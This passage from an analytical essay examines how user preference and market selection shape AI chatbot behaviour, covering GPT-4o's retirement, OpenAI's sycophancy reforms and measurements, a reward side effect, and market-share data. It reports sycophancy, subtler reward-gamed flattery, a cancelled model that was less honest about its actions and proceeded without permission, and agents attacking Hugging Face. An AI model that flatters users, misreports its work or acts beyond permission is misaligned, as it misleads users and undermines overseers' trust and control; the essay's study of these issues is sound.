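OpenAI (2026) says that feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. GPT-4o's successors could therefore regain some of its appeal because users had asked for it, without copying its parameters. This inheritance was selective because staff decided which parts of the old personality to bring back.

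On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*, relaying a report by TechCrunch, gives about 800,000. That figure is probably too high, because it applies the daily share to 800 million weekly users.

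The 0.1% figure doesn't measure how many people would have preferred GPT-4o, because OpenAI had made another model the default, limited GPT-4o to paying customers and required them to select it. If only 5% of users had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose, which is still a small minority.

Some of that minority cared a great deal about GPT-4o. Wu collected 61,846 original posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, published between August 2025 and March 2026. The writers valued the relationship they had built through long use and doubted that the newer models were adequate replacements. The hashtag mostly attracts supporters, and one person can post many times, so the posts show why people wanted to keep GPT-4o but not how many did. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes users who were trying to build their own versions, using the original as a source of training material.

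OpenAI retired GPT-4o anyway, along with several other models, to concentrate on the models most people used. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after its launch. Some business customers kept access to GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. But Wu found that on 17 February the company removed the version that tracked ChatGPT's updates, and that the newest fixed version dated from November 2024. So even developers could no longer use the later GPT-4o that many people had wanted to save.

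By Wu's count, GPT-4o spent 641 days in ChatGPT, 451 of them as the default. HH lasted less than a week, although it had won its live test. In an ordinary market, a product with a few hundred thousand devoted customers might survive in a niche. A hosted model can survive only if its developer keeps running it or lets someone else run it. GPT-4o came back for six months because users were attached to it and OpenAI agreed to restore it.

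### Whether the new procedure worked

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider stopping a release over problems with personality, deception, reliability or false claims, even when an A/B test looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, give expert testers more weight, offer an early trial to users who wanted to give direct feedback, and give long-term satisfaction more weight in training. It promised to announce even small updates, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* now describe changes as small as an adjustment to response style.

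The first measured results came in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model on a fixed set of messages. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. Training had helped create this habit, and OpenAI reduced it by training the new models against a sycophancy score, which it considers more effective than changing a system prompt.

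If sycophancy scores are used as a reward, however, a model may learn to flatter in ways that the scoring method doesn't recognise, and the score then stops being an independent check. *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises this concern, arguing that training against visible sycophancy will eventually make it subtler and more dangerous, but accepts that subtler flattery was an improvement in the short term.

Outside tests suggest the improvement is real. In August 2026 the nonprofit AI lab Transluce published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and simulated users in a mental health crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised data that made the simulated users more realistic.

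The results can't be credited to OpenAI's new procedure alone, because other companies' models also improved. Transluce also had to test the older models through their APIs, where they may have behaved differently from the chatbots the public used.

OpenAI has since added tests that rely on experts' judgement. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes an October 2025 update developed with more than 170 mental health experts. The update came with new tests for problems such as emotional reliance, and GPT-5 had by then been the default model for almost two months. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test that more than 80 licensed experts helped OpenAI develop, which covers everyday conversations as well as emergencies.

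A later episode shows that unintended effects of a reward could still reach users. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI had proposed a choice of personalities as one response to the sycophancy affair.

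The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per answer about 78 times that of other answers. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, and further training on the model's own outputs probably reinforced it. OpenAI discovered the problem through complaints and staff reports. By the time it understood the cause, it had released GPT-5.4 and begun training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit. The company had less reason to test for goblins than for flattery because goblins are harmless, but it had still failed to notice the reward behind the habit through several releases.

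Flattery also persisted. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 to give shorter answers with less excessive praise, mainly for free ChatGPT users, according to Tom's Guide. Two weeks earlier, Arizona's attorney general had sued the company. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* reports that she accused it of concealing features that made ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic" and kept people on it longer.

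In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is the most direct evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop its release. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. Deception was on the 2025 list of reasons to stop a release, but OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months before the cancellation, so the company might have stopped this model even without the reforms. The report also doesn't mention any live test that favoured the model, so the decision may have been easier than the one about HH, which users had said they liked.

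## Market data: how strongly customers select between rival products

Customers often drop one AI model for another within months, but many of them move to a newer model from the same company. Capability, price and the software people already use all affect which products grow, and public data can't separate their effects from those of a chatbot's behaviour. Developers can also copy a rival's popular behaviour before they lose many customers, so the behaviour may spread through the whole market while market shares barely change.

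### What a market share counts

ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market in 2026 was estimated at about 46% by monthly users and more than 81% by sessions. The first estimate is from the research firm Sensor Tower, reported in Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026). The second is from Graphite, reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Someone who opens Gemini once a month counts as one monthly user, just like someone who uses it every day, but adds far fewer sessions.

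*New Data* (Kantrowitz, 2026) gives figures from a third firm, Apptopia, for Americans who use the mobile apps daily. For developers, Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Vercel, a platform programmers use to run models from many companies.

| Data from | Who or what they cover | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor Tower | Monthly users worldwide | End of May 2026 | ChatGPT 46.4%, Gemini 27.7%, Claude 10.3% |
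| Apptopia | Daily US users of the mobile apps | January 2026 | ChatGPT 45.3%, Gemini 25.1%, Grok 15.2% |
| Graphite | Web and app sessions on six chatbots | September 2026 | ChatGPT over 81% |
| Vercel | Developers' text traffic and spending on one platform | August 2026 | Open models over half of traffic, Anthropic nearly two-thirds of spending |

A product can lose market share without losing customers. ChatGPT's share of daily users in Apptopia's data fell by a third in a year, from 69.1% in January 2025, but the market grew by 152% over the same period. If that figure refers to the same users, ChatGPT's own daily users rose by about 65%. People can also start using a second chatbot without giving up the first. By the end of 2025, 20% of chatbot users had at least two apps, up from 5% two years earlier.

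Vercel's customers favoured Claude in their spending, but they sent more of their text to open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Spending is the share that matters under the selection mechanism Marginal Revolution describes, in which a satisfied customer's money helps to pay for the next generation of models.

Much of the detailed evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) reports that its traffic comes disproportionately from programming and role-play apps. OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so its customers probably move between models more readily than most businesses do.

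### Leaving a model but not the company

Individual models lose their place quickly. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of all usage. The same ten had about 30% in September and none in February, before their release.

In *State of AI* (2026), OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z grouped users by the month they started using a model, then checked how many were still active later. In the groups that kept the most users, which started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, about 40% were active in the fifth month, equivalent to losing about 17% of the remaining users each month. Most other groups shrank faster.

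Those who stayed were not simply following the most capable model. The research institute Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one capability score and tracks which model has the highest. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models then took the lead by June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. GPT-5 took over in August 2025, while many of the Gemini users were still using Gemini. (Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a new lead, even if it is within the margin of error.)

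*State of AI* explains the loyal groups with a "glass slipper" theory. When a model is the first to solve a customer's problem, the customer builds systems around it and has little reason to switch later. This is plausible, but the researchers mostly rely on early users staying as evidence that the model solved a new problem. Those early users may also have been more committed from the start than people who arrived later.

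Many customers who stop using a model switch to another from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Fradkin found that use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell but use of rival models showed no obvious change. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak.

Anthropic's prospectus also reports a net revenue retention of about 900%. As The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* explains, this means that for every $100 a group of customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, including those who left or cut back. But the figure doesn't measure how many customers stayed, since it would be the same if half of them had left and the rest had increased their spending eighteenfold.

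This evidence bears on whether success is heritable among AI products, which Lewontin's test for evolution requires. Demirer and colleagues found that the lead for programming on OpenRouter passed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 and then to Claude 4 and 4.5, soon after each release, until xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 overtook them. So a successful model's successor tended to succeed, at least in programming for about a year. But the models also shared a brand and a sales force, and customers could choose a successor for its brand even if it behaved quite differently. Biologists have the same difficulty separating inheritance from environment when parents and offspring grow up in the same conditions.

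### Price, placement and the cost of moving

The estimated effect of price depends on which products are compared. Across all the models on OpenRouter, those that cost 10% less have only about 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, according to *State of AI*. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same model at different prices. In their preferred estimates, a host that cut its price by 10% gained slightly more than 10% in usage.

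The first comparison doesn't separate price from quality, because expensive models are often better. Comparing hosts of the same model largely removes this problem, since the parameters are nominally the same. The result supports the prediction that customers respond to price even when a model's parameters don't change. However, OpenRouter can automatically send requests to a cheaper host, so part of the response comes from its software rather than from customers' decisions.

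Customers consider more than price when choosing a model. Open models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score, yet Demirer and colleagues found that open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. The benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, or customers may value privacy, support or a familiar brand.

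What customers want from a model also depends on the task. The average model score, weighted by use, was 0.51 in programming and 0.32 in translation, on a scale where the best model scored above 0.7. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, so the gap fits the prediction that accuracy attracts buyers who can check answers. But programming may also need more capable models than translation.

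Distribution can bring in users before they have compared any products. Gemini's monthly users rose from 285 million in May 2025 to 662 million a year later, as Google built it into Android, Gmail and Search. About 81% of its users were on Android, versus 70% for ChatGPT, according to Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market*. Gemini also grew by more than 800% on iPhones, where Google has no such advantage, so Android can't fully explain its growth. In the business market, Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). A default setting can also hide a preference, as when people who wanted GPT-4o had to select it themselves in its last months in ChatGPT.

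Switching products takes effort. A new chatbot lacks the information the old one stored about a user's job, family or projects, and a business may have to rewrite its prompts and test its software again. Suppose switching takes five hours and the better product saves two minutes a day. The user recovers that time after 150 days. With the lead changing every seven weeks, about three other models will have taken the lead by then, and one of them may belong to the company the user left, so rapid progress can be a reason to stay.

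Many businesses rely on one model. Demirer and colleagues also studied Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still gave over 90% of their usage to a single model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports a similar pattern in OpenRouter data through April 2026. In the latest month, only 35.8% of applications used at least two models, and the median application sent all of its tokens to one. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) finds that customers of hosted open models often stay on older versions, probably in part because they have already built them into their systems.

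In a Zapier survey of 500 American executives, 47% said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off its service the next day, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Zapier sells software that connects many AI services, so it benefits when companies worry about depending on one. A sudden shutdown is also much harder to handle than a planned move to another supplier.

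### Isolating the effect of a behaviour

Claude's growth in early 2026 shows why revenue or user numbers can't be credited to a single model behaviour. Its monthly users rose from 60.2 million in December 2025 to 245 million in May 2026. During those months Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. OpenAI signed an agreement with the US Department of Defense in February, after which more people uninstalled ChatGPT. An analyst at Sensor Tower attributes Claude's growth to rising demand from professionals and developers. People may also have liked the way Claude talks, but we can't tell that from the total number of users.

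The slowdown that followed is just as hard to explain. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, after growing by 145% in the second. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi mentions concerns about how the company's Fable model retains data, several Claude models that people disliked, an impressive rival from OpenAI, and a possible seasonal dip.

A statistical analysis would need each cause to vary separately. If growth depends on capability, price, distribution, publicity and tone, and a researcher has data on four product releases, there are four equations with five unknowns. Infinitely many combinations of effects fit such data perfectly, including some in which tone has no effect and others in which it matters most.

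A study could isolate one behaviour by giving two randomly chosen groups the same model, at the same price and in the same app, and changing only how readily it disagrees with them. Researchers would have to follow both groups for months and record their use of rival products, because someone who cancels may have switched or stopped using chatbots. If colleagues discuss their chatbots, it would be better to assign whole workplaces at random. The researchers could also vary the price. If the version that disagrees more readily kept as many subscribers at $22 a month as the other did at $20, customers close to cancelling would value that difference at about $2 a month.

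The closest published experiments compare versions of a single product. When Slingshot AI instructed its chatbot Ash to be honest rather than agreeable, next-day retention rose. Price and brand can't explain the rise because only the prompt changed. But a rewritten prompt can change several behaviours at once, and a 48-hour test doesn't show whether anyone later left for a rival or would have paid more. A gain of a few per cent would also be undetectable in data on a product whose user base quadrupled in five months.

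Sudden product withdrawals can provide evidence about switching costs. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic temporarily switched off its top models for everyone because it could not otherwise comply in time with an order to block foreign nationals. A software executive quoted by ITPro said that teams that had planned for such an event barely noticed, while others had to scramble. Records of where customers went, and whether they came back, could show how much loyalty comes from switching costs. They would be weak evidence about the effect of tone, because a customer who returned would get all of Claude's traits together.

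### Selection between firms

Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that markets can favour good practices even when nobody knows which practices are good. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, although none of them knew where the petrol was. Similarly, firms that make a profit survive in a market, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

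So far, AI developers have not needed profits to survive. Reuters reports that Anthropic had nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025 and operating losses of more than $8 billion. Investors covered the difference because they expected future growth. Investors look at sales, so customers still matter, but a company with enough funding can keep an unpopular behaviour in its product for years.

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that successful firms carry forward routines, their regular ways of doing things, and compared these to genes. An AI developer's routines include its instructions to raters, its choice of live tests and its rules for stopping a release, and they can outlast many models. If customers left a company whose chatbots kept flattering them, selection could favour companies with better release procedures, but only over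 years.

Giovanni Dosi and colleagues tested how strongly markets reward better firms. A simple evolutionary model predicts that

growth of a firm = A × (its productivity − average productivity of its industry)

where A measures the strength of selection. In *Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth* (2015), they studied manufacturers in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. A firm's productivity relative to its rivals predicted little of its growth. Changes in productivity predicted more, but accounted for only about 15% to 20% of the variation in growth rates. Even at 20%, if both quantities followed a normal distribution, the firm that improved more would grow faster in only about 65 of every 100 pairs.

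These figures may not apply directly to AI companies. Selection should be stronger among AI models because a developer can sometimes replace one by changing a line of code, whereas a manufacturer may need months to approve a new parts supplier. But there are only a few leading AI companies, and single decisions can have large effects. Anthropic's two biggest customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025, so a decision by either could have changed the company's growth more than a small improvement in Claude's manners would. And if a company's overall productivity predicts its growth only weakly, one habit of its chatbot should normally predict growth even more weakly, because the chatbot's behaviour is only part of what makes the company productive.

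### Copying a popular behaviour

A behaviour can spread even when selection between firms is weak, because firms can copy it. Suppose two chatbots each have half the users, and only one of them asks a clarifying question when a request is vague. Users slightly prefer this, so 52.5% of those who compare the products choose that chatbot. If 10% of users reconsider their choice each month, its share rises to only about 50.9% after four months. If the rival then copies the habit, every user has a chatbot that asks clarifying questions.

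The share of users with such a chatbot rose from 50% to 100%. In the Price equation, selection between products accounts for 0.9 points of that rise, and the rival's retraining accounts for the other 49.1. Someone who looked only at market shares would conclude that customers had hardly cared.

A four-month delay is realistic for things that are much harder to copy than a habit such as asking questions. According to Epoch AI, the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones in overall capability since January 2026. That figure measures how quickly developers catch up, whether or not they copied anything. Adding a habit may require only a new paragraph in the system prompt, so a competitor could do it within days.

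Customer choice can still matter when copying is this fast, because the rival may have acted on early signs that people liked the habit. But growth is a poor guide to what is worth copying. Alchian expected firms to imitate whatever successful firms had in common, because they couldn't tell what had caused the success. Gemini gained 377 million monthly users in the year to May 2026. A competitor that credited this growth to Gemini's tone and copied that tone would still lack Gemini's place on Android phones. Habits, whether harmless or harmful, could spread between companies this way even if they never attracted a customer.

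Another limit, which Nelson and Winter pointed out, is that an imitator can usually see a rival's product but not the routines behind it, so it has to find its own way to the same result. Two chatbots might therefore be equally frank in ordinary conversation, where a competitor can observe them, but differ in how honestly they report on a long task that nobody checks.
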